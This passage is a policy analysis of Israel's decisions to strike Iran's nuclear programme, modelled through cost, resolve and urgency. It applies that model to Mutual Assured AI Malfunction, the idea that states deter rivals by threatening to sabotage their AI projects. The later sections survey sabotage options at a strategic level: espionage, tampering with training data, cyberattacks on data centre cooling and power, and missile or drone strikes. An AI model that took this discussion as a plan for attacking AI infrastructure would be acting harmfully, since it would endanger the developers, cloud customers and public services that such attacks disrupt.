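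For the government with a V of 100 and an exposed rival, striking now is worth 70 − 35 = 35. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger disappears within a year. If the government expects the rival to be just as exposed next year, waiting is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 35 = 41.5, so it waits. If it expects the rival to have rebuilt its defences by then, a strike next year would be worse than doing nothing. Waiting is then worth only 0.1 × 100 = 10, so it strikes now. The decision changes because the forecast differs, while the government's resolve and the cost of acting now stay the same.

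If the chance of the danger disappearing peacefully were above 35%, the Israeli government would wait to strike even though the window was closing. Khamenei's rejection of the American terms on 4 June 2025 presumably lowered Israel's estimate of that chance.

A rival's progress towards a bomb also makes waiting worse. Suppose the rival will stay exposed but might finish its bomb during the year, after which a strike would be useless. In this example, the government strikes now if it thinks the chance of the rival finishing is above about 19%. So an attack after years of restraint could be due to smaller expected losses from striking, greater resolve, greater urgency, or a combination of these.

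### Theories of windows and preventive war

Political scientists have long disagreed about how often such calculations lead to war. In *Causes of War* (1999), Van Evera argues that war is more likely when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply. The declining state wants to fight early, while the rising state wants to delay war until it is stronger. He calls a fading chance to attack a "window of opportunity" and a state's own growing weakness a "window of vulnerability." In his terms, Iran's period of vulnerability would be Israel's window of opportunity.

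He argues that windows also damage diplomacy. A declining state has little reason to trust an agreement that its rival can break once the rival is stronger, and it hurries negotiations because its bargaining power is shrinking. The exception is an agreement that freezes the balance of power. This helps explain why Israel wanted Washington to demand an end to Iranian enrichment and feared a deal like the 2015 one, under which Iran could have rebuilt its defences while keeping its centrifuges.

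A state with a temporary military advantage may still decide against war, as the United States did in the early 1950s. Van Evera examines this case, in which a huge military build-up gave the United States a temporary lead over the Soviet Union. In September 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations required starting a war at "the most propitious moment", but he did not start one. The American lead was going to fade into equality rather than inferiority, war no longer looked inevitable after Stalin's death, and American officials expected a war to be costly and unpopular with allies. Van Evera concludes that such a window can lead a state to risk war but not to begin one. Israel had stronger reasons to act in June 2025, since it expected to face a much larger missile force, considered an Iranian bomb intolerable and no longer faced active opposition from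 its main ally.

Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), describes the underlying logic as "better now than later". He argues that the motive is stronger when the chance of winning now is high and the expected cost is low, which corresponds to a high q and a low C. For a limited strike on a rival about to cross a military threshold, such as acquiring nuclear weapons, he also considers how long the rival would need to rebuild. If it could rebuild within a few years, the benefit might not justify the risk. He notes that the United States let both the Soviet Union and China acquire the bomb, and says he knows of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself.

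Richard Ned Lebow is more doubtful about the whole idea. His 1984 article *Windows of opportunity*, which Van Evera classes as "somewhat skeptical", asked whether states really jump through windows. He goes further in *The Past and Future of War*, where he finds in data going back to 1648 that rising, great and dominant powers have fought much more often for standing than for security or material gain. A review of his book *Why Nations Still Fight* (2026) reports that states which started wars after 1945 mostly lost them or missed their political goals, because leaders consistently failed to weigh costs and benefits.

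If Lebow is right that leaders do not weigh costs, a falling cost cannot explain why they attack. The Israeli record only partly supports him. The plans of 2010 to 2012 ran into objections about losses and readiness, and the June 2025 war killed far fewer Israelis than officials had feared. In those cases Israeli leaders did weigh the costs and, if anything, overestimated them. The 2026 war fits Lebow's claim better, since Trump approved it before the United States had prepared for the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Van Evera also thinks leaders often see windows that do not exist or are too small to use, and he counts Israel's window of 1956 among them.

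### Threats, bluffs and attacks on nuclear sites

Daryl Press, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, separates a state's credibility from its reputation. Marquez (2014), in *Daryl Press in “The Atlantic”*, quotes his view that others believe a threat if the state has the power to carry it out and an interest in doing so, even if it "has bluffed in the past". HuffPost summarises his theory as treating credibility as the product of power and interest, which resembles q × V. Press found in American and British archives that Soviet threats became more credible between 1958 and 1962, although Moscow repeatedly backed down from them.

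In the model, past bluffs might matter so little because a government that holds back when acting requires a resolve of 180 shows only that its resolve is below 180. Its restraint is almost no evidence of what it would do if acting required a resolve of only 50. American intelligence agencies seem to have reasoned this way about Israel. Late in 2024 they warned that Israel would probably attack in the first half of 2025, even though it had not carried out its threats for more than a decade.

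*Credibility Matters*, a paper from the American defence think tank CSBA, puts more weight on how others judge a state's will. It argues that a state with enormous forces is not credible if it seems unwilling to use them. Press's formula also makes credibility depend on will, through a state's interests, so the two views conflict only if observers judge will by past behaviour instead of by the interests at stake. For Israel, interests were the better guide, because its earlier restraint had many explanations other than a lack of will.

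States rarely attack nuclear programmes, but Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which they targeted the nuclear facilities or materials of countries without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked a nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. They found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred attackers. Governments accepted serious consequences when they thought a particular rival's bomb would be a grave threat.

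The most direct statistical challenge to a pure cost explanation comes from Fuhrmann and Kreps. One of their main findings is that attacks are more likely between states with a history of violent conflict. According to a record of replications, another team reran that calculation with the original data and code and got the same coefficient, about 2.84, with a standard error of about 1.01, which confirms the arithmetic but not the interpretation.

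The finding is easier to reconcile with Israel's behaviour if the threat and the cost of acting matter at different stages. A grave threat may explain why a government starts planning an attack, while the cost determines whether it goes ahead. Israel "seriously considered" attacking Iran for well over a decade and perceived a high threat throughout. Statistics that compare many pairs of states are better at explaining why Israel planned to attack Iran in particular than why it attacked in 2025. The theory behind them does give one reason to expect a change in 2024, because Israel and Iran first fired on each other openly that year.

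### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what should have happened if one explanation were enough on its own.

| | Lower cost | Greater resolve | Greater urgency from Iran's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the model | C falls or q rises | V rises | Waiting becomes more dangerous |
| Attack on Iran | Comes soon after Hezbollah and Iran's air defences weaken | Comes soon after 7 October 2023, even at a high price | Comes soon after new evidence of a move towards a bomb |
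| Hezbollah in October 2023 | Israel holds back while the rockets are intact | Israel attacks despite the rockets | No clear prediction |
| Strike of 26 October 2024 | Israel spares targets that would anger Washington | Israel hits the nuclear sites anyway | Israel hits the nuclear sites if Iran seems close to a bomb |
| Planning for 2026 | Israel waits for help or for a weaker Iran | Israel attacks alone if it must | Israel attacks as Iran rebuilds |

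### The timing of the attack on Iran

Israel attacked Iran 20 months after 7 October 2023 but less than seven months after Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire. It began planning the campaign in earnest in October 2024, when Hezbollah was collapsing. This timing would be expected if Israel acted because the cost of acting had fallen. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that Israel's resolve had grown, because for most of 2024 the Israeli military was busy in Gaza and on the Lebanese border and could hardly have fought a long war with Iran as well.

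Iran's nuclear progress explains the timing of the strikes less well. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60% since 2021, so if progress towards a bomb had been enough to prompt an attack, Israel would have had good reason to strike in 2022 or 2023.

Israel's forecasts about Iran's air defences, missile production and underground plants all meant that an attack would soon be harder, so the window for one was closing. They explain why Israel wanted to attack by June 2025, but they would have mattered little if attacking then had still been as risky as it was in 2012.

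The explanations are also hard to separate because Hezbollah's defeat may have made waiting more dangerous as well as making an attack less risky. Van Evera treats officials' explanations as an important test of his theory, but they are little help here because Israeli officials described the attack as both an opportunity and a necessity.

### The attack on Hezbollah that Netanyahu refused

On 11 October 2023, four days after the Hamas attack, Netanyahu refused to attack Hezbollah. Israel's leaders were as shocked and angry then as they would ever be, but whatever the attack had done to his resolve, it had not made him willing to risk the destruction he expected in Tel Aviv.

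The test is indirect, because he may have been willing to accept greater losses to stop an Iranian bomb than to destroy Hezbollah's rockets. But attacking Iran in 2023 would have risked retaliation with those same rockets, along with Iran's own missiles.

The dispute also shows that "Israel's resolve" is a simplification. Gallant and Halevi, the defence minister and the chief of staff, looked at the same arsenal and wanted to attack. They may have had more resolve than Netanyahu, or they may have expected an attack to bring less harm to Israel. A state's behaviour can therefore change because different people are deciding.

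By 2025, Israel could take larger risks than in 2023 even if nobody's resolve had changed, because fewer people in the war room could object. The Jerusalem Post's *How Israel almost decimated Hezbollah days after Oct. 7*, a review of Bob and Kaufman's book, describes how Netanyahu, Gallant and Gantz balanced one another for much of the war, though who was hawkish and who was dovish changed from one decision to the next. After Gantz quit and Netanyahu fired Gallant, the war room became "the prime minister’s personal domain".

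This cannot be the whole explanation, because Netanyahu was the cautious one in 2023, when he refused to attack Hezbollah, and the driving force behind the attack on Iran in 2025. According to Barak, he had also been willing to attack Iran between 2010 and 2012. This record looks more like a response to changing risks than a steady rise in resolve, although Barak's account is self-serving and the targets were different.

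### Restraint in October 2024 and April 2025

On 26 October 2024 Israel spared Iran's nuclear sites and oil industry, as Biden wanted. The cost explanation easily accounts for this, since angering Washington is part of C. If Israel's resolve had grown, we would expect it to have attacked at least some of those targets. But Israel was still unprepared for a long campaign, so q was also low, and even a very determined government might have waited.

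Israel's wait after Trump's refusal in April 2025 is more informative, because Israel was nearly ready to strike by then. By waiting, it accepted some military risk to reduce the political damage.

Israel had made a similar choice before the war of June 1967. Van Evera recounts that Israeli officers thought each day of delay would add 200 casualties if war came, because Arab armies were gathering on the borders. They also believed that whoever struck first would have a large advantage. The government nevertheless took an extra week to seek American approval. The similarity suggests that Israel was weighing Washington's opposition in 2025 much as it had in 1967.

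### The planning for 2026

The doubts of Israel's commanders about attacking Iran alone in 2026 closely fit the model. They expected to achieve little, which meant a low q, and worried about missiles hitting Israeli cities, which meant a high C. American participation raised q and lowered C. *Operation Roaring Lion* (2026), a newsletter by the Israeli commentator Segal, puts the total by the April ceasefire at more than 11,000 American strikes and 5,000 Israeli ones. The United States carried out about two-thirds of the bombing.

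Van Evera allows for such cases by distinguishing windows that come from changes inside states, such as a military build-up, from windows that open because a state briefly has more allies than usual. One of his examples is Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt. Egypt had just bought a large quantity of Czech arms, and Israel had a rare chance to fight alongside Britain and France.

Urgency also mattered again. Segal writes that after June 2025 Iran put "every available Iranian dollar" into rebuilding its missile force and recovered fairly quickly. The phrase is surely an exaggeration, but it fits Israeli commanders' worries about the missiles Iran would fire in response.

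The best argument that Israel's resolve grew in this period is that Netanyahu ordered plans for a solo attack when his generals saw little to gain from it. But the June 2025 war had done Israel much less harm than planners had feared. Netanyahu could therefore expect less harm from another attack than he had before, and order one without being any more determined. His resolve also had limits, since he gave way when Trump opposed a strike in the autumn of 2026.

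Israel's readiness to attack twice in eight months is harder to reconcile with Levy's point that a strike may not be worth the risk if the rival can soon rebuild. The BESA Center explains it through the security doctrine of David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister. He held that Israel could not reshape the region or end its hostility, and could only use force from time to time to remove extreme threats and gain temporary security. A government that thinks this way will risk a strike to gain a few years of delay, and do so again later. But the doctrine is as old as the state, and Israeli leaders were already describing delay as the objective in 2012, so the doctrine does not show that anything changed after 7 October.

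### What 7 October changed

Many Israelis say that 7 October did change how their country thinks about threats. Segal sums up the new thinking as "intentions do not matter—capabilities do". Before the attack, Israeli intelligence put much of its effort into judging whether enemies intended to attack, and it misjudged Hamas disastrously. Halbfinger and Bergman report that Israel no longer trusts its intelligence services to read its enemies' intentions. When an enemy bent on Israel's destruction starts to acquire the means to achieve it, Israel now sees a need to destroy those means whenever it gets the chance.

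Such a change would raise V. Suppose a rival's weapon would do harm of 400 if used, and intelligence analysts estimate a 25% chance of that. A government that weighs harm by probability would value removing the weapon at 100. If it stops trusting the estimate and assumes a 50% chance instead, that value rises to 200. This is above the 180 it needed to strike the well-defended rival in the earlier example, so the new doctrine could lead to an attack even if the rival had not weakened.

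The doctrine would also explain why Israel cared so little whether Khamenei had decided to build a bomb. Shira Efron, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, told Halbfinger and Bergman in March 2026 that whether Iran was really on the verge of a weapon "doesn’t even really matter at this point".

Israeli leaders may also have become more willing to take risks. Levy observes that elected politicians face the consequences of a war they start, while the consequences of delay often fall on their successors. On 7 October the consequences of delay were terrible for the government in office, so Israeli leaders could no longer assume that those of a growing threat would fall on a later government. Levy also cites research showing that people take greater risks when they face losses. Both arguments are plausible for Netanyahu, but they are general and nobody has tested them on him.

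Israel's conduct in Syria is some of the clearest evidence that it now gave more weight to its enemies' capabilities. In December 2024, within days of Assad's fall, it destroyed most of Syria's main weapons before the new rulers had shown what they would do with them. But Syria could hardly respond, so the strikes are evidence of how Israel chose its targets, not of how much harm it would accept. In Lebanon, Israel had let Hezbollah build up its arsenal for 17 years after the 2006 war, but it kept striking almost daily after the ceasefire of November 2024. That is a real change in policy, though Israel was again acting against a much less dangerous enemy than before.

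Israel's approach to nuclear programmes changed less. It bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the Syrian one in 2007 without waiting for either country to build a weapon. Netanyahu's 2012 red line was a stage of uranium enrichment, so he was already judging the nuclear threat by capability rather than by a decision to build a bomb. Applying that standard to rockets and armed groups on Israel's borders was newer, because Israeli governments had for years relied on their enemies' restraint there.

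Most accounts of the new doctrine also date from after Israel's successes. Saying that Israel must destroy every dangerous capability is easy when it has just shown that it can do so with little harm to itself. Halbfinger and Bergman's phrase "whenever it gets the chance" makes the doctrine depend on opportunity.

### Did Israel pay a price it had earlier refused?

An explanation based only on cost has a serious weakness because Israel created much of the opening itself. The BESA Center writes that the long war after 7 October removed Hamas and Hezbollah, the "outposts" that had deterred Israel from attacking Iran's nuclear programme. To remove Hezbollah, Israel had to go to war while the group still had most of its rockets. Netanyahu refused that risk in October 2023 but accepted it in September 2024, which suggests that Israel's resolve had grown.

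His reasons for changing his mind suggest that he now expected an attack to do Israel less harm. The air strikes of 25 August 2024 had persuaded him that Israel could avoid most of the deaths he had feared. He also no longer needed American backing to invade Gaza, since Israel had done so almost a year earlier. Waiting had also become more dangerous, because Hezbollah might discover the explosives in its pagers. These reasons alone could have led a government with unchanged resolve to refuse to attack in 2023 and then attack in 2024.

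Netanyahu is the source for much of this, and he has good reason to present a year of delay as careful timing. In mid-September 2024, no one could have been sure that Hezbollah would fire so little, since it still had tens of thousands of rockets after the pagers exploded. Netanyahu accepted a substantial chance of the war he had refused a year earlier, and the most natural explanation is that his resolve had grown somewhat.

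Other Israeli actions in 2024 point the same way. Israel killed Iranian generals at a consular building in April and the leader of Hamas in Tehran in July, while Hezbollah's arsenal was intact. In April Israel may not have expected Iran to fire back from its own soil. By July it knew Iran might, but also knew how little damage Iran's first attack had done.

None of this shows that Israel would have accepted greater losses than before to stop an Iranian bomb. It attacked Hezbollah to end the rocket fire from Lebanon and to destroy a dangerous enemy on its border. It began planning the June campaign against Iran in earnest only after the fighting in Lebanon had started. By the time Israel's leaders were deciding whether to attack Iran, they had already borne the losses of the Lebanon war and could not recover them by holding back. The strike on Iran's air defences in October 2024 was a more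 direct step towards June 2025, but it took little resolve because Israel carried it out from long range and within Biden's limits.

The June 2025 attack may have risked nearly as many deaths as Netanyahu had refused to risk in 2023. Miri Eisin's worst case for a war with Iran was 5,000 deaths, the low end of what Netanyahu had feared from Hezbollah, though a worst case is higher than the expected toll. The case that Israel's resolve had grown would be much stronger if the military told ministers in June that thousands of deaths were likely and they approved the attack anyway.

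### How much each change mattered

If Hezbollah had still had its leaders and full arsenal in June 2025, attacking Iran would have required Netanyahu to risk the war he had refused in 2023, and to justify it without clear proof that Iran was building a bomb. Israel would probably have held back or pressed the United States to act first.

The effect of Israel's greater resolve is harder to isolate, because 7 October both raised that resolve and led to the war that destroyed Hezbollah's power. By Barak's account, he and Netanyahu tried to attack Iran in three successive years, when the risks were much greater. If Hezbollah had collapsed and Iran had lost its air defences for some unrelated reason, and the American president had stopped objecting, their plan would have had a good chance of approval even with Israeli leaders thinking as they did in 2012. The Hamas attack therefore contributed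 to the war with Iran mainly through the fighting it set off, and only secondarily by making Israel more willing to accept losses.

If Israel had expected Iran to stay exposed for years, it would have been under less pressure to attack in June. It could have let the American negotiations run on and attacked later at no greater risk. Forecasts that Iran would recover made the summer of 2025 look like a deadline. The Israeli government already wanted to attack and could now do so at acceptable risk, and the forecasts persuaded it not to wait.

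## Would threats against AI projects also wait for windows of vulnerability?

States would probably not wait for a window of vulnerability to sabotage a rival's AI project secretly, and they might never attack it openly. By most accounts, Israel sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme for years before bombing it, and a state alarmed by a rival's AI project could also start hacking early. But if the rival were the United States or China, bombing its data centres would risk nuclear retaliation. Israel greatly reduced the risk of retaliation by defeating Iran's ally Hezbollah, but defeating an American or Chinese ally would not remove the rival's nuclear weapons. AI may also advance too quickly for a state to wait years for an opening.

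### What MAIM would deter

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rival states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the AI company Scale AI.

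Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it first might invent weapons that left its rivals defenceless or, if it lost control of the AI, might endanger everyone. Rivals would be in danger either way, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable such a project before it succeeds.

They single out an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to produce better AI systems. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working together, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if research sped up only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would take a year, and rivals might never catch up.

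MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which nuclear powers deterred each other by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, however, a state attacks because its rival's AI project has come too close to success, even if the rival has attacked nobody. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), written three months after the June 2025 war, compared this to American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is a good one, but it raises a problem for MAIM, since Israel threatened Iran for more than a decade and openly attacked the nuclear sites only when Iran was exposed.

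### Why sabotage might need no opening

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of attacks that starts with espionage, such as reading developers' messages. The next rung is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers quietly spoil a training run. A state could then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants. Missile strikes on data centres come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary. The top rung consists of attacks on many data centres at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

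Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be relatively easy. A single undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects. Training runs often fail on their own, so engineers might mistake sabotage for an ordinary failure. They add that most AI companies have lax security and that powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take a long time and slow a developer down.

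If all this is right, a threatener does not have to wait for a window of vulnerability, because its rival's project is vulnerable from the start. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions only a closing window, warning that a rival's pursuit of a decisive weapon could tempt states "to act before their window closes". Its examples are Bertrand Russell, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the American government, which seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Both the Soviet Union and China went on to build their arsenals without being attacked.

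Nobody has shown that sabotage would be so easy. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* points out that most critics of MAIM ask whether governments would dare to attack, although nobody knows how hard it would be to stop a rival's AI development. A state that could sabotage one training run might still be unable to keep a superpower from ever completing one.

### Would a rival believe the threat?

The best-known criticism of the proposal came eight days later from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary published by the American research organisation RAND. Mazarr restates their argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The three think the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They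 also think that intelligence would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that constant readiness to attack could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Rehman and colleagues also argue that the threat gives a developer little reason to stop, because it would lose about as much by halting its project as it would if a rival sabotaged it. The argument is strongest for quiet cyberattacks, which might do the target little harm beyond the loss of the project. Bombing does more harm, as Iran's losses in June 2025 showed.

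Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Frightened governments would misread each other anyway, and MAIM would at least give them agreed escalation steps and reasons to accept inspections. They also argue that a threat can be useful even if it does not stop a project. The developer would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the riskiest methods, such as a recursion. If it continued, a series of small attacks would show that its rival was increasingly alarmed.

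Iran's record partly supports this reply. Sabotage, sanctions and threats did not make Iran give up enrichment, but it did accept the limits of the 2015 deal. Pressure seems to have worked best when Iran could gain something by complying. A threat to sabotage an AI project gives the target nothing to gain by complying unless those making the threat also agree to limit their own project.

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive an attack would have to be. But the same threat might make MAIM fail, because cyberattacks on power plants are one of MAIM's methods. A Chinese government that wanted to cut the power to an American AI project would have to worry about nuclear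 retaliation.

### Air defence and the protection of data centres

Israel began the June 2025 war by attacking Iran's air defences because its pilots had to fly over the country repeatedly. A missile attack on data centres would not require that first step. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles. In that respect, an attacker would not have to wait for its rival's defences to weaken.

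However, the number of targets matters as much as the defences around them. Israel hit more than 1,480 targets in twelve days, largely because its aircraft could soon operate freely over Iran. Neither the United States nor China could expect that freedom over the other's territory. A few missiles might stop a dangerous project that depended on one or two enormous data centres, but the RAND objection would be much stronger if the project could move to hundreds of smaller sites.

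The closest parallel to Fordow would be an underground data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one would take three to five times as long as an ordinary data centre, and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and adding ten times as many chips later would be close to impossible. They add that a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

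A long construction period could create a deadline like those that drove Israeli planning, such as Iran's entry into Barak's "zone of immunity". A government watching a rival build a huge data centre inside a mountain would know roughly when it could no longer destroy the site. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

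### Hezbollah's rockets and nuclear weapons

Hezbollah's arsenal protected Iran, but it was in Lebanon, where Israel could attack it separately. The United States and China have nuclear weapons of their own. Both keep some on submarines, where they would probably survive a surprise attack. If either country's allies were defeated as completely as Hezbollah was, that country would be just as able to destroy its rival's cities. In the earlier model, the expected harm from an open attack would stay enormous, and only extraordinary resolve could justify one.

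The risk of nuclear retaliation might fall if one side gained the superweapons that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, such as sensors that could find submarines throughout the ocean and defences that could stop an enemy's missiles. But the state with the best AI would probably get these first, so a state that was falling behind would find its rival harder to attack as time passed. Israel had some reason to hope that Hezbollah would become weaker, but a lagging superpower could not expect its rival's nuclear arsenal to weaken.

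Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the nuclear peace. In his view, the superpowers avoided war because neither could strike first without suffering retaliation, not because each constantly threatened to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM does not need retaliation to deter a developer, but a government deciding whether to carry out its threat still has to consider how the target would respond.

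Nuclear weapons deter missile strikes on data centres much better than they deter hacking. No government is likely to start a nuclear war because a training run failed for unknown reasons. A government might start one if missiles were flying towards its territory, especially if it could not tell what warheads they carried. The target could also retaliate without nuclear weapons by sabotaging the attacker's own AI projects, which would be just as vulnerable if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about how easy sabotage is.

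### Uranium, chips and copied models

Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but it need not destroy the AI model. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, which its developer can copy and store elsewhere. The chips are like Iran's centrifuges, which are expensive and take time to replace, while the weights are more like its enriched uranium, which was not eliminated by two wars. Weights are easier to save than uranium because one surviving copy is enough to restore the model.

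However, a saved copy is of limited use without chips. The recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would need thousands of AI researchers running at once. An attacker that destroyed enough computing power could delay a recursion even if every weight survived, just as Israel settled for delaying Iran's nuclear program.

Secretly corrupting a training run might do more harm than bombing, because the developer could unknowingly copy the damage along with the model. But once engineers discovered the damage, they could probably go back to an earlier version. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, questions whether sabotage could keep a rival from making progress.

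### Inspectors and spies

The IAEA could measure Iran's enriched uranium, so Israeli and American officials had a reasonable idea of how long further enrichment would take, whatever Khamenei intended. No inspectors measure AI projects this way, and nobody knows what they should measure.

According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the visible signs of AI progress, such as chips, data centres and electricity use, are an incomplete guide because better algorithms, model designs and uses of data can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and surprised American officials with how much it had achieved with fewer resources. At least a dozen American companies are developing advanced models, many at several sites. Governments would also have strong reasons to spread false information about their progress.

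According to AI Frontiers, American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake it for a bid for superintelligence and order an unnecessary attack. They might also miss a new model design and discover too late that China had taken a decisive lead.

This uncertainty could either hasten or delay an attack. A government that can't tell how close its rival is doesn't know how long it can safely wait, which favours acting early. But it would also struggle to convince ministers, allies and the public that an attack was necessary. Israel attacked in June 2025 without evidence that Iran had begun to build a bomb, but by then it expected much less harm from retaliation than it once had. A government facing nuclear retaliation would surely demand better evidence.

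Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections, including some carried out by AI systems that could check a data centre without revealing its secrets. Inspections would reduce the problem, but AI Frontiers objects that such AI inspectors do not exist yet and might arrive too late.

### The attacks on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after Israel and the United States attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a nearby explosion damaged the third, in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports the Uptime Institute's judgement that this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

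The attack knocked out two of the three groups of data centres in AWS's UAE region. Banking and payment services failed, Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes structural damage, power cuts and water damage from fire-suppression systems. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* describes a later reported attack, which came a day after the Revolutionary Guards threatened several American technology companies.

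These attacks support the claim that data centres are physically vulnerable. Iran did not have to destroy an air defence system first or use its best missiles. Brookings notes that reinforced buildings, jamming and air defences are costly and may not reliably stop repeated attacks by cheap drones.

The strikes on AWS facilities are much weaker evidence that states would attack a rival's AI project to stop it. Iranian state media said the Guards targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the American military used AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's AI model Claude, but did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. Nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop the development of a more advanced model. Amazon also helped customers move their services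 to other regions, which shows how dispersal can limit the effect of such an attack.

Iran was also already at war, and its enemies had killed its supreme leader the day before. Attacking data centres too could hardly have made its situation much worse. A war that starts for other reasons can therefore create an opening for such attacks. If the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, for example, either might attack data centres that it would have left alone in peacetime.

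In May 2025 Trump announced agreements to build data centres for advanced AI in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. These sites could be easier targets than data centres in the United States, because neither country has nuclear weapons and an attack there would not be an attack on American territory. An attacker would still have to expect an American response.

### How long could a threatener wait?

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites nearly 13 years after Netanyahu demanded a red line at the United Nations, and 230 days after its 26 October strike on Iran's air defences. AI could change a great deal even in 230 days.

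One rough measure is the task horizon used by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. It is how long a task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it in half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave a doubling time of roughly four months. The table applies both rates to periods from Israel's conflict with Iran.

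| Period | Days | Growth at four months per doubling | Growth at 89 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's refusal in April 2025 to the June 2025 war | 67 | 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 26 October strike to the June 2025 war | 230 | 3.7-fold | 6-fold |
| Start of the June 2025 war to start of the 2026 war | 260 | 4.4-fold | 7.6-fold |
| Netanyahu's refusal to attack Hezbollah to the June 2025 war | 611 | 32-fold | 117-fold |

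At these rates, if models could manage one-hour tasks on the day of the October strike, they would have managed tasks of about four to six hours by June. The 89-day figure is probably a little too low, because METR corrected its method in March 2026 and lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

A government cannot tell from either rate when to attack. Nobody knows what task horizon would allow a recursion or produce a decisive weapon, and METR considers its current measurements unreliable above 16 hours. A longer horizon does not translate directly into military power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. Scientists would still have to test discoveries, and factories would still have to build products, which could take years. If he is right, a rival would have more time than the table suggests.

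A recursion could leave a threatener much less time. Hendrycks and Khoja report that another critic, David Abecassis, thinks one could finish in days or weeks. That would leave no time for anything like Trump's 60-day ultimatum. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. That might leave time for an ultimatum, but a threatener could hardly wait years for an opening.

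Israel could wait so long partly because Iran enriched uranium to 60% for four years without rushing to build a bomb. AI developers have commercial reasons to keep improving their models, so anyone threatening a rival's AI project could not count on it to pause for years just short of the threshold they feared.

### Acting early, never or through a brief opening

A country threatening a rival's AI project gains little by waiting if the rival may soon pull ahead and retaliation will not become less dangerous. This favors sabotaging the project early, while it is small and the rival has less reason to respond violently. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

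But early action is also the hardest to justify, because the target would not yet have done anything forbidden and the project might never have become dangerous. Israel could at least point to uranium enriched far beyond civilian needs and to an expired American deadline. A government that attacked every promising AI project would make mistakes and be in permanent conflict with its rival.

A threatener might therefore never attack openly, just as the United States never attacked the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes. A government that expects to catch up has little reason to risk nuclear war, and according to Mazarr, neither Washington nor Beijing yet seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat in AI. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as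 much as having the best model.

A spy agency's window for acting against an AI project might last for weeks and have nothing to do with the balance of military power. The agency may discover a software flaw or recruit an engineer, then lose its access when the company repairs the flaw or the engineer leaves. Israel similarly risked losing its opening when Hezbollah began to examine the pagers Israel had booby-trapped.

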